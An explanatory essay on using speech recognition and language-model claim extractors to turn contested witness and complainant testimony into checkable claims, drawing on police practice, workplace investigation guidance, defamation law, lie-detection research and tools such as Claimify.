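# Using AI to extract checkable claims from contested testimony

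## Accounts, allegations and the records made from them

Claim extraction means turning a text into separate statements that someone can check one at a time. Police officers, employers, caseworkers and courts have long done this by hand, working out which parts of a person's account they can compare with a document, a recording or what another witness says. Many now give some of this work to a language model, an AI system that predicts text from the text a user supplies. Hertfordshire police have tried one that drafts witness statements, and the Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, has tried one that summarises asylum interviews.

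What goes into these systems is an account: what a person says happened, in their own words and order. An account becomes contested testimony when someone else disputes it, or may dispute it, and a decision depends on it. The decision may concern a job, a prosecution or permission to stay in a country. Here is an invented account, which a worker gives to an employer's investigator:

> On 3 March my supervisor, Mr Cole, told me to change the dates on two inspection forms. I refused, and after that he cut my shifts. I think he was scared of the audit. Sam told me he had done the same to her. Whenever he closed the office door I felt threatened.

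An allegation is a statement, not yet established or rejected, that a person did something wrong. Most listeners will hear at least two here: that Mr Cole told the worker to falsify records, and that he cut the worker's shifts as punishment for refusing. The worker has not quite said either. The new dates may have been the right ones, and listeners infer the punishment from the words "after that". "Scared of the audit" is the worker's inference about a motive. The worker knows about Sam's experience only from Sam. The last sentence describes a feeling and ties it to something Mr Cole did with a door, apparently more than once. Mr Cole may deny all of this, or agree that he cut the shifts and give a different reason.

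### From speech to finding

Suppose an investigator in Britain meets a worker while someone takes notes, and the worker then reviews and signs them. Acas, the public body that advises employers and workers on disputes, explains in *Step 5*, its guidance on witnesses, that the signed notes usually become the witness statement. A witness who writes a statement without a meeting should give dates, times and places, what they saw, heard or know, and how they learned of it.

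The next step is to list the allegations. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that employers hold an early meeting to agree the specific matters they will investigate. Another firm, Kingsley Napley (2026), says the employer has a legal duty to investigate every allegation that is reasonably capable of investigation, even if the complaint as a whole is broad or thin on evidence. Probably nobody will look into an allegation that is left off the list. The worker's list might have two entries, or three if the investigator includes the closed door.

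The investigator then seeks evidence from the two forms, the rotas for February and March, the date of the audit and Sam. The last document is a report. In Acas' template, *Investigation report* (2026), the investigator summarises each witness statement, quotes from it where relevant, and states which facts the investigation established and which it could not establish. The investigator may also recommend formal action, informal action or no action. Acas advises that the conclusions should be the investigator's own, even if the personnel department has helped. If the employer takes the matter further, Mr Cole should get a copy of the written evidence, and a disciplinary hearing considers any sanction.

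More people handle a criminal case. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in England and Wales. Police interview the witness and write a statement, then summarise the case. For more serious offences, a prosecutor reads this material and considers whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Defence lawyers read the evidence and advise their client on whether to plead guilty. If the case goes to trial, magistrates or a jury hear the witness in person, and the defence barrister looks for differences between the testimony and the statement.

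Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports* that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve the case.

### Why an early error travels

Police take care to preserve physical evidence as they found it, but Haworth observes in *Tapes, transcripts and trials* that interview evidence is not treated the same way and changes format repeatedly between the interview room and the courtroom. People also tend to work from the newest and most convenient version. According to *For the Record*, a study of English police interviews, lawyers and courts generally rely on the transcript once it exists and seldom use the audio.

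If the worker says "whenever he closed the office door" and the note-taker writes "when", the list of allegations will contain a single incident instead of a repeated one. The investigator will then ask colleagues about that one occasion. If nobody remembers it, the report will record the fact as not established, even though everyone after the note-taker did their job properly.

A police officer who takes over a colleague's case is in much the same position. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues describe a workshop on AI in policing where one participant said that a mistake in an AI handover summary "is just going to persist". Fradella and White give an example of a mistake that might persist, from an Australian officer's test of Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, on a past case. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm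 had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said that there were no threats.

Calder and colleagues describe how a detail added in error may make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or ruin a strong case if the defence notices the detail and uses it to attack the witness. Correcting the draft before the witness signs doesn't entirely solve this, because the police should still list the faulty version among their unused material, where the defence can find it and suggest that the witness first told a different story.

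### Four tasks

These are four separate jobs, and any one can go wrong independently of the others. Some products do several of them in one step, which makes it easy to treat them as one job.

| Task | What it does | Example from the worker's second sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing | Turns speech into written words | "I refused, and after that he cut my shifts." |
| Summarising | Turns a long text into a short one | "The worker reports losing shifts after refusing an instruction." |
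| Extracting claims | Turns a text into separate statements | "The worker refused to change the dates." "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts." "The cut came after the refusal." |
| Judging truth | Compares claims with outside evidence | "According to the rota, the worker's hours fell from 10 March." |

Anyone who has the recording can check a transcript, a summary or a list of claims against it. Judging whether the account is true requires evidence from outside it, such as the rota, the forms or Mr Cole's reply, because even an accurate list of claims will repeat whatever is false in the account. Deleting just the words "the worker reports" from the summary in the table turns an investigator's note of what someone said into an assertion that it happened.

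### How the software works

Transcription relies on automatic speech recognition, which identifies the speech sounds in the audio and then predicts the most probable sequence of words to match them. Prediction helps when the speaker mumbles or the recording is noisy, but it also means the system sometimes produces a likely sentence instead of the one the speaker said.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested one such system on thirteen young British men with regional accents, in a quiet room with good microphones. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 88.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning. The worrying ones are the quarter or so that changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original,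 such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that". The usual accuracy score, word error rate, hides such cases because it counts every wrong word equally. If someone says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" get the same score.

A language model produces the summaries and lists of claims. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns which words tend to follow which others. A user then gives it a prompt, which consists of an instruction and the material to apply it to. The instruction might be "Summarise this interview in a hundred words" or "list each factual statement separately". The model builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the prompt and the answer so far.

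The model writes a new text rather than cutting passages out of the old one, though it can reproduce them word for word. When the transcript is part of its input, the most likely continuation is usually a faithful one. But a story about a supervisor, a refusal and lost shifts resembles many stories about retaliation, so "retaliated" may well be a likely word whether or not the worker would choose it. When a model adds content that its source doesn't support, people call it a hallucination. Speech recognition can also produce invented content. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the evidence for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) warns against treating speech recognition as a neutral recording device.

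### Short claims and connected stories

Investigators need short, separate claims because they have to put each point to Mr Cole, match it with evidence, and mark it as established or not. They can't do that with a whole story at once, since parts of it may be true and other parts mistaken. Participants in the policing workshop who tried an AI tool on body-camera video also strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to prose. One of them said "You'd rather have the points than an essay", because people read things into a narrative.

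Much of an account's meaning lies in its order, its wording and the links between its parts. "The worker refused" and "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts" could both be true in a month when he cut everyone's shifts. The accusation depends on the words "after that", which link the two events. Sam's sentence depends even more on the sentences around it. "The same" could mean that Mr Cole asked Sam to change dates, or that he cut Sam's shifts, or both, so the sentence cannot be checked on its own. Calder and colleagues note that someone's exact words may also be essential to establishing an element of an offence.

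Bullet points may not even solve the problem the workshop participants had in mind. A reader who sees a refusal on one line and a cut shift on the next will probably still connect them, perhaps more firmly than the worker did.

### The case for using AI, and the case against

AI extraction should be compared with the records people produce unaided, which are often inaccurate. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 real police interviews of witnesses and victims with the statements that officers wrote and the witnesses signed. Every statement contained errors. The share of details that matched the interview ranged from 19% to 87%. Thirteen statements included something the witness had never mentioned, and one witness who "couldn't hear what was being said" signed a statement recalling the conversation. The sample is small and the interviews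 date from an evaluation published in 2001, though Milne and colleagues argue that practice had hardly changed since.

Part of the explanation is overload. The officer has to listen, remember, think of the next question and take notes at once, while the witness may be recalling events out of order. Software that takes over the writing could leave the officer free to listen, which seems to be its main attraction for busy services.

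The other argument for AI is that it saves time. According to figures that Harrington and colleagues cite, a person often needs four to ten hours to transcribe an hour of speech, while software may need less than a minute. The Crown Court in England and Wales has a record number of cases waiting. Sargeant sees a strong case for AI where backlogs are worst, provided it frees staff for complex work with people and doesn't replace their judgment.

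The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, cites a 2024 study by Adams and colleagues that found no time savings from Draft One. It also describes a newer experiment in which researchers gave 92 senior officers 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and asked them to pick out the AI-assisted ones. The officers' guesses were no better than a coin flip. They then rated the reports, and still scored the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Those ratings measure how accurate a report seems to an experienced reader, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the footage.

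The effects on the people who give the accounts are even harder to judge. Sargeant mapped 45 tools in British civil, family and administrative justice and found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process.

Human checkers can miss errors, although nearly everyone proposes a human check as the safeguard. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, missed several in their first rounds of correcting transcripts. Some employers may also stop agreeing the notes with the interviewee. SHRM, an association for personnel managers, lists no longer needing to do so among the possible benefits of automated notetaking. Under Acas' guidance, the worker could change "when" back to "whenever" at that step.

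## What makes a statement checkable

A checkable claim is a statement that obtainable evidence, beyond the speaker's own word, could support or contradict. What is obtainable depends on who is checking and when, so it makes little sense to call a statement checkable without specifying both. The employer can check whether Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts, because it keeps the rotas and the payroll. A journalist who hears the same account probably can't get either, and would have to rely on the worker's payslips or a colleague willing to talk. If the employer deletes its rotas after a year, the claim may become uncheckable for everybody.

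Definitions written for software tend to leave out what evidence the checker has. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding false statements in answers written by language models. It defines a fact as an assertion that someone could objectively verify as true or false, and the claim that shifts were cut fits that definition. But the system takes its evidence from the top ten snippets of a Google search, which won't include the rota, so it would presumably label the claim "Unverifiable", even though the employer could check it against its own records.

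Checkability is also separate from truth. If Mr Cole was on leave on 3 March, the worker's first sentence is false, and the leave record makes it easy to check. If he gave the instruction quietly with nobody near, the sentence may be true, but there may be nothing to check it against. An investigator can still ask him, and an admission would more or less settle the matter, but a denial would be of little use.

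How checkable a statement is doesn't depend on how important it is. It is easy to establish whether there were two forms or three, but the answer hardly matters. The case probably depends on the reason for the cut in shifts, which is hard to establish. Checkability also differs from credibility, meaning how far a listener believes the speaker, because a rota can confirm what a witness says even if nobody trusts that witness.

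Checkability also comes in degrees. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, point out that nobody can check what a person saw or heard until that person ties it to a time and place, and that a named witness is easier to check with than "a neighbour". The worker names Sam and dates the instruction, but gives no dates for the closed door. An investigator can ask for those dates during the interview, which software working from a finished transcript can't do.

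### Fact and opinion in defamation law

American courts have spent decades on a similar problem in defamation cases, where someone sues over a statement that damaged their reputation. The speaker may have to pay for a false statement of fact but not for a mere opinion.

The D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a Marxist professor who was about to become head of a university department. Two newspaper columnists wrote that he wanted to use his classroom to prepare for revolution, and quoted an unnamed political scientist who said he had "no status within the profession". The court held that all of this was opinion. It started from easy cases. That Mr Jones had ten drinks at the office party and hit two cars on the way home is a fact, because people could have seen it. That he is "a despicable politician" is an opinion. "Mr.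 Jones is an alcoholic" lies in between, since it sounds like a conclusion from events that the speaker hasn't described. For statements like that, the court considered four factors:

- whether the words have a precise meaning that people generally share
- whether anyone could objectively show the statement to be true or false
- what the rest of the article or speech would lead a reader to expect
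- the wider setting, because readers take an opinion column differently from a front-page story

"Told me to change the dates" counts as fact under all four factors. "I think he was scared of the audit" is harder to classify. People know roughly what "scared" means, and some evidence could bear on whether he was. But the worker seems to be explaining the earlier events rather than reporting a new one, and begins with "I think". The court believed that readers tend to "discount that which follows" such phrases, although it thought they do little to soften an accusation of crime. However, the worker is talking to a workplace investigator, and people in that setting expect to hear facts. The factors conflict, and the court didn't say how to weigh them.

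The U.S. Supreme Court corrected this approach in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Michael Milkovich, a school wrestling coach, had testified about a brawl at a match, and a columnist wrote that anyone who was there "knows in his heart" that Milkovich lied under oath. The Ohio courts applied the four factors and called this opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page. The Supreme Court reversed, refusing to create a separate protection for anything labelled opinion and calling the contrast between opinion and fact an "artificial dichotomy". Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts supporting that conclusion, and can do as much damage as someone who omits "In my opinion". In a case about a newspaper and a matter of public concern, the test is whether the statement implies something provably false. The perjury charge did, because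 a court could compare what Milkovich told the athletics board with what he later told the judge. Pure value judgements stay protected, such as the remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

One of the local D.C. courts later read this as a rejection of the multi-factor test, but not of the earlier decision's discussion of opinion columns. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the majority had still looked at the wording, the context and whether the statement was verifiable. So the factors are still reasonable things to consider, as long as nobody uses them to divide sentences into two categories.

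A filter that discards sentences beginning "I think" will discard checkable claims. "I think he cut my shifts on the 10th" is about as checkable as the same sentence without "I think". The phrase indicates how sure the worker is, but has no bearing on whether a rota exists. The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, since the speaker may not think so, or Jones may not have lied. The worker may likewise be sincere about Mr Cole's fear but wrong about it.

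Brennan accepted the rule but disagreed about the column, which he read as an obvious guess. In his example, a speaker who has never met Jones hears him say he is 25, thinks he looks 16, and concludes, "I think Jones lied about his age". Listeners know everything the guess is based on and can make up their own minds. The worker, by contrast, gives no reasons for thinking Mr Cole was scared. The worker may have watched him panic over an email from the auditors, or may only have known that an audit was due. The investigator needs to ask, because the answer may contain several checkable claims or none. Nobody will ask if software has already deleted the sentence as opinion.

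### Checkable details as a sign of honesty

Psychologists also use checkability to detect lies. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the Verifiability Approach for this purpose. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, describes the dilemma it is based on. Liars want to give details because people are more inclined to believe a detailed account, but an investigator might check those details. One solution is to give plenty of details that nobody can check. Truthful people don't have this worry, so their accounts should contain more checkable details.

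*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte et al., 2021) gives the exact rules for counting verifiable details. Coders mark the details of what the speaker saw, heard, felt or did, and when and where it happened. A detail is verifiable if it relates to an activity that the speaker carried out with an identifiable person, that an identifiable person witnessed, or that left a record. Camera footage counts as a record even if the speaker only believes it exists. In the paper's worked example, a student describes buying a sandwich. His exchange with the person at the counter is verifiable because an investigator could trace that person. The coders leave out his remarks that he had skipped breakfast and felt overwhelmed, which they class as reasoning and emotion.

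Nobody checks anything at this stage, so "verifiable" means roughly that a detail sounds as if someone could check it. Mr Cole's instruction would probably count under these rules, because the worker names him as the other person in the conversation. The score would be the same even though he is also the person most likely to deny it.

In an early experiment by the method's inventors, truth tellers and liars differed by 1.14 standard deviations in the number of verifiable details they gave. Verschuere and colleagues independently repeated the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam. The liars stole an exam paper while the truth tellers went about their usual business on campus. After hearing that an interviewer would look for checkable details, everyone wrote a statement claiming to have done only the usual things. Truth tellers gave 7.2 verifiable details on average and liars 3.8, a difference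 of 0.50 standard deviations, less than half the original. Counting all details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with a difference of 0.80 standard deviations.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a difference close to the replication's. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, reports 0.42, and *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* reports 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen truth teller gives more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. The effect is real but a poor basis for judging one person. The pooled effect was also substantially larger for suspects' alibis, and the worker is not giving an alibi.

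### Why missing details prove little

Much of any true account can't be checked. In *Verifiable information in truthful statements* (Boskovic, Delmas and colleagues, 2025), people were asked what they had done the previous afternoon, and only a little over half of the details in their honest answers were verifiable. Honest people also have no particular reason to think about what an investigator could look up. *Applying the Verifiability Approach After a Delay* warns that truth tellers who don't know that checkable details matter may report few of them and sound like liars.

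Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, show that the share of verifiable details in a report is a better sign of honesty when people know those details might be checked. They asked 410 people to describe a COVID infection, which half had really had and half made up. Among people who received no explanation, verifiable details made up 27% of the honest reports and 28% of the invented ones, although the honest reports contained a larger number of them. Among people who knew that someone might verify their details, the shares were 48% and 18%. An investigator who never asked the worker for checkable details therefore learns very little from finding few of them.

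Private events are probably the worst case for the method. *Statement validity assessment of students' sexual assault accounts* compared 39 students who honestly described an assault, 48 who had been assaulted and left it out, and 95 who invented one. The Verifiability Approach showed no significant differences between the groups. On another measure, coders rated the invented accounts as more coherent than the honest ones. This is one study with fairly small groups, but the result is unsurprising, since there are seldom witnesses or records that could confirm an account of an assault.

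Missing details count against someone only to the extent that a truthful person would have supplied them. Suppose that 90% of liars and 80% of truthful people would offer nothing checkable about what happened behind a closed office door. If the worker offers nothing checkable, an investigator who started at even odds should raise the probability that the worker is lying from 50% to about 53%. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* notes that most verbal indicators are things that truth tellers do more often, and few are things that liars do more often. Failing to find a sign of honesty is much weaker evidence of lying than finding a sign of deceit would be.

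A list of extracted claims could unintentionally lead readers back to the same bad inference. Mr Cole has the rota, the emails and the meeting diary, so he can fill his reply with dates. If software returns twenty checkable claims from him and six from the worker, a reader may well conclude that he is more honest, when the difference really comes from his access to records.

### Motives, causes and feelings

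"Scared of the audit" is an interpretation, something a speaker or reader infers from events. No document records Mr Cole's fear, but the investigator can find out when the audit was due, whether Mr Cole knew about it, what he wrote to colleagues that week and whether he asked anyone else to tidy up paperwork. If he learned of the audit only in April, the worker's theory about his motive on 3 March becomes much weaker. An anxious message sent on 2 March would support the theory, though he may have been anxious about the audit and still have had a good reason to correct two dates.

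Claims about cause work in much the same way. The rota can show whether the cut in shifts came after the refusal, but not whether the refusal was the reason. A single fact could disprove that link, such as a draft rota from February with the shorter hours already in it. Supporting it takes more work, because the investigator would want to know who else lost hours, whether they had refused anything, who set the rota, what reason Mr Cole gave at the time, and whether that reason has since changed. Even if all of that favoured the worker, there could be another explanation, so somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide.

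Only the speaker can observe a feeling directly, but feelings often affect what people do. Ribatti and colleagues note that symptoms such as fatigue are difficult to verify, but that doctor's appointments, prescriptions and test results are not. A worker who felt threatened may have told a friend, asked to change desks or started to avoid the office. Such evidence would support the claim that the worker was afraid, but it would not show that Mr Cole meant to frighten anyone. A worker who did none of these things may have been just as afraid.

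### Words that describe and judge at once

Suppose the worker had said "he harassed me" or "he retaliated". The worker would be claiming both that something happened and that it was wrong. The D.C. Circuit considered several words of this type. The meaning of a criminal accusation depends on social rules, but people understand those rules so well that they take the accusation as a definite statement of fact. A New York court had earlier allowed a judge to sue over the word "corrupt", which implies bribes or something like them, but had found "incompetent" too vague. The D.C. Circuit thought "indoctrination" was too vague in a university, where people can disagree about whether the same teaching is indoctrination or vigorous teaching.

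"Retaliated" is fairly easy to break into separate claims. It implies that the worker did something, that Mr Cole then did something harmful to the worker, and that he did it because of what the worker had done. "Harassed" is harder to break down because it covers so many kinds of behaviour. *Can I Say "No"?*, a study of six Quebec universities, used a questionnaire that asks about 21 specific items, so respondents don't have to decide whether their experience counts as harassment. Even so, the study's definition of sexual harassment includes behaviour that results in "insulting, hostile, and degrading attitudes". Witnesses can confirm that a supervisor made a remark, but whether it was degrading is a judgement, and people who agree on its exact words may still disagree about that.

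So a list of acts cannot fully replace the word. An investigator can check the acts, but someone must then apply a standard to them to decide whether the word fits. Some courts already record the acts and the legal judgement separately. In Slovak criminal verdicts, the judge describes what the offender did and then states which offence it amounts to. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) told a language model to copy the description without the legal evaluation, and its output closely matched the human-labelled passage in about 92% of 400 verdicts. The model had two advantages that it would not have with a worker's account. Slovak judges open and close these passages with set phrases, and a judge had already established the facts.

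If the worker does say "harassed", the extracted claims should probably keep it as the worker's word and put the acts directly beside it. An older libel case suggests this approach. People at a public meeting called a property developer's bargaining with a city "blackmail", and a local newspaper reported this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the report was not libel, because the paper had also described the developer's proposals accurately and readers could see that nobody was alleging a crime. Without that description, readers might have taken the word as a criminal accusation.

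### The account, sentence by sentence

The table divides the five sentences wherever the kind of statement changes. Another careful reader might divide them a little differently.

| The worker's words | Kind of statement | What could support or contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "On 3 March my supervisor, Mr Cole, told me to change the dates on two inspection forms." | An event the worker took part in | Attendance records, messages, anyone within earshot, Mr Cole's reply |
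| "I refused" | An event the worker took part in | The dates now on the forms, any written refusal, Mr Cole's reply |
| "and after that he cut my shifts." | An event, with a cause implied | Rotas, payroll, a log of who changed the rota and when, other people's hours |
| "I think he was scared of the audit." | An interpretation of motive, with a hedge | The audit date, what Mr Cole knew of it, what he said or wrote about it |
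| "Sam told me" | A conversation the worker took part in | Sam |
| "he had done the same to her." | An event the worker knows of only from Sam | Sam's own account, her rota, any forms she handled |
| "Whenever he closed the office door" | A repeated event without dates | Colleagues, and any dates the worker can add |
| "I felt threatened." | A feeling | What the worker told other people or did at the time |

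The opening sentence may be one of the hardest to check, even though it gives a date, a name and a number. The worker refused, so the forms may be unchanged, which would fit both the worker's account and a denial by Mr Cole. Even the sentence about fear, which looks the least factual, contains something to check, because it assumes there was an audit and a diary can show whether there was one.

Sam's sentence contains two claims that need separate answers. Judge Bork, writing separately in the Ollman case, remarked that whether other people hold an opinion is a question of fact, whatever one thinks of the opinion itself. Similarly, Sam can confirm that she said this to the worker, but the investigator would still have to find out whether it was true.

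### Whether to drop what nobody can check

Some extraction tools are designed to discard subjective material. Xu and colleagues instruct their model to leave out "subjective or ambiguous content", which is sensible when the text is a chatbot's answer to a factual question. The best argument for doing the same with testimony is fairness to the accused. Mr Cole can produce a rota, but it's hard to see how he could show that he wasn't scared. The D.C. Circuit worried that jurors who cannot verify a statement may decide according to whether they approve of the statement, its author or its subject. An investigator who reads that the worker felt threatened could do the same.

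But some rules depend on exactly this material. In American defamation law, a public official who sues over criticism of their official conduct must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a speaker who says "I think Jones lied" without really thinking so may supply proof of malice. The case can then depend on what the speaker believed, which courts decide from evidence. An employer's policy might also define harassment partly by its effect on the person, much as the Quebec questionnaire does. Under such a policy, the worker's last sentence may be the only evidence of effect in the account, and an extractor that drops it would weaken the complaint before anyone investigates it.

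Interpretations are also useful as leads. Without the sentence about the audit, the investigator might never ask when the audit was.

On balance, leaving out statements about intent or effect seems justified only in the list of facts that the investigator will try to establish, and only when no rule makes intent or effect relevant. Extraction software cannot take the applicable rule into account unless someone includes it in the prompt. The worker's account should stay whole, with "I felt threatened" recorded as what the worker felt. Changing this to "Mr Cole threatened the worker" in the list of allegations adds a claim that the worker never made.

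## How software extracts claims from text

Most claim-extraction software comes from fact-checking, where journalists test what politicians and social media users say in public. More recently, researchers have used it to check chatbots' answers. Nearly all the published measurements of its performance come from these two uses, so an employer who runs a worker's complaint through it is relying on evidence from rather different texts.

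### The fact-checking pipeline

A fact-checking system works in steps, each using the output of the one before. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps behind CheckThat!, a yearly competition for such systems. The system first decides which claims in a text deserve checking. It then looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claims, because false claims tend to return in new words, and gathers further evidence. Finally, it gives a verdict, which may lie between true and false, and writes an article explaining it. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a version with an extra step near the start, in which software rewrites each chosen claim in a short, clean form. Claim extraction covers both finding the claims and rewriting them.

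Given the worker's account, such a system might pick out the cut in shifts, rewrite it as "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts after the worker refused to change the dates", then find the rota and compare the claim with it. It would find no earlier fact-check, although the employer might hold earlier complaints about Mr Cole.

Later steps can't easily repair a bad extraction. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a detector for contradictions between legal documents. When its developers planted four conflicts in a set of test documents, the detector found only one, and they traced all three misses to the extraction step. In one case, the software had never extracted the event. The test was tiny, but this kind of failure is to be expected.

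Keeping extraction separate from the verdict can also help when the speaker has an interest in the outcome. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested whether language models could judge sales deals from the transcript of a sales representative's pitch. In 31 cases, the company's records ruled the deal out, although the representative had said it was acceptable. Every model approved at least 87% of these deals. Results were better when the model only extracted a few facts from the pitch and ordinary code compared them with the records. An investigator should probably also have the model extract facts to check against records, rather than ask it whether the worker's story is true.

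### Choosing which claims to check

Fact-checkers call a claim check-worthy if it deserves the effort of checking. "Water is wet" is a factual claim, but nobody needs to check it. For *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled 200 claims from chatbot conversations as check-worthy or not. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.67 for claims from one extraction method and 0.58 for claims from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

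The two extraction methods differed much more than the two people did. Using the same language model on the same 3,000 conversations, one method produced 31,108 claims and the other 90,797. The annotators judged 64% of the claims they sampled from the longer list check-worthy, against 40% for the shorter list, so the longer list wasn't padded with trivia. The number of claims on a list therefore depends heavily on the software and is a poor measure of how much a person alleged.

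Newsrooms choose which claims to check by criteria such as public interest and possible harm, and can drop the rest. If Kingsley Napley is right about employers' duty to investigate, employers can't ignore the lower-priority claims. A check-worthiness filter might rank the closed office door well below the falsified dates, and an investigator who saw only the top of the ranking would never ask about the door.

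### From spotting sentences to listing facts

Early tools only flagged sentences. ClaimBuster, which Hassan and colleagues described in 2017, looked for statements that the public would want checked. In 2021, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues published a labelling scheme from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. They thought check-worthiness was too subjective, so they focused on whether a sentence contains a factual claim.

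A single sentence from a chatbot can mix true and false statements, so checking chatbot text requires units smaller than a sentence. FActScore (2023) breaks a generated text into very small facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) extended FActScore's instructions and added a separate step that rewrites each fact to make sense on its own. VeriScore (2024) uses one prompt to sort, split and rewrite sentences, and can also mark a sentence as containing nothing verifiable. SAFE has no instructions for such sentences. In a later comparison, it extracted claims from 98.7% of the sentences in a set of chatbot answers, although human annotators found factual claims in only 63% of them.

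The recent competitions are less informative about extraction than their names suggest. CheckThat! set a task in 2025 to turn messy social media posts in 20 languages into clean claims. The organisers scored entries by how closely their wording matched a professional fact-checker's version. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) lists 17 entries, the best of which scored 0.457 out of 1. The UNH team, who came ninth, noticed that some extracted claims were much more useful to a fact-checker than others, and that some focused on the poster's tone or motives, but that the scores hardly reflected these differences. According to *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the task also involved making informal language formal, which an investigator should not want done to a witness's words.

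The three CheckThat! tasks for 2026 do not include claim extraction. In one of them, teams are given a claim, a verdict and the evidence, and must write a full article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry that came third of nine with a score of 0.428, against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. Most of the gain came from better citations. The entry was no better than the baseline at limiting its statements to what the expert's article supported.

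AVeriTeC, another competition, also starts from a claim that somebody has already extracted. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the 2025 winner scored 0.33 on a thousand new claims. A correct verdict counted only if the evidence for it was good enough. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) reports that the rules allowed only open models and less than a minute per claim, so the result is a poor guide to what the best AI systems can do.

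### Claimify, stage by stage

Claimify, from Microsoft Research, probably has the most detailed published design and testing of any extractor. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes it and prints its prompts in full. Other developers have since borrowed from it, including Xu and colleagues, who used its criteria to filter the training data for their own system. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between Claimify and an extractor from 2026.

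Claimify takes a question and an answer and splits the answer into sentences. It then puts each sentence, along with up to five preceding sentences, through three stages. In each stage, a language model follows a long prompt.

The first stage is selection, in which the model checks each sentence for specific, verifiable content and then keeps the sentence, drops it, or rewrites it without the uncheckable part. For example, a sentence about neutron stars that spin at "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" is rewritten to keep the number and remove "mind blowing". The model does this three times, and the sentence moves to the next stage if at least two attempts find something verifiable. "I think he was scared of the audit" would probably be dropped, because the prompt lists interpretations as unverifiable. "Whenever he closed the office door I felt threatened" might become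 "He closed the office door", which is checkable but almost useless without the feeling of threat.

In the second stage, disambiguation, the model checks each sentence for words with unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It then assesses whether a group of readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on one meaning. If they would, it rewrites the sentence with that meaning spelled out. If even one ambiguity remains, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and discards all of it, including any clear parts. This happened to 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model.

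Claimify checks especially for interpretations that an author may have added to someone else's statement. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a sentence about floods in Libya, which says the U.N. found that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". That lesson could have come from the U.N. or from the writer. The model classified the sentence as one that readers wouldn't agree on, so Claimify discarded all of it, including the finding about illness, which was clear.

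That precaution is sensible for a chatbot's answer, where the comment is usually filler, but in testimony the author is the witness. Suppose the worker had said, "Sam told me he cut her shifts too, showing how he treats people who say no." It's unclear whether Sam or the worker drew that conclusion, so under the same rule the software would discard the report about Sam's shifts because of the remark attached to it.

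The last stage is decomposition. The model splits what is left into simple claims that a fact-checker could understand without seeing anything else. It puts any context it infers in square brackets. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", the claim becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Metropolitansky and Larson point out that inferred content is less reliable than what the sentence states, and the brackets show which content was inferred.

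Brackets would be useful in a list of allegations. If an entry read "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts [because the worker refused to change the dates]", anyone could see that the software had added the reason and ask the worker about it.

### What "the same" would become

"Sam told me he had done the same to her" would probably pass selection because of the prompt's instruction to ignore unclear words at that stage. At the disambiguation stage, readers would agree that "he" is Mr Cole and "her" is Sam, even though the grammar allows Sam to be "he". They would probably disagree about "the same", since "done to her" fits the lost shifts only a little better than the instruction to change dates. Under its rules, Claimify should then discard the sentence, including the clear statement that Sam, the only possible witness the worker names, had told the worker something about Mr Cole.

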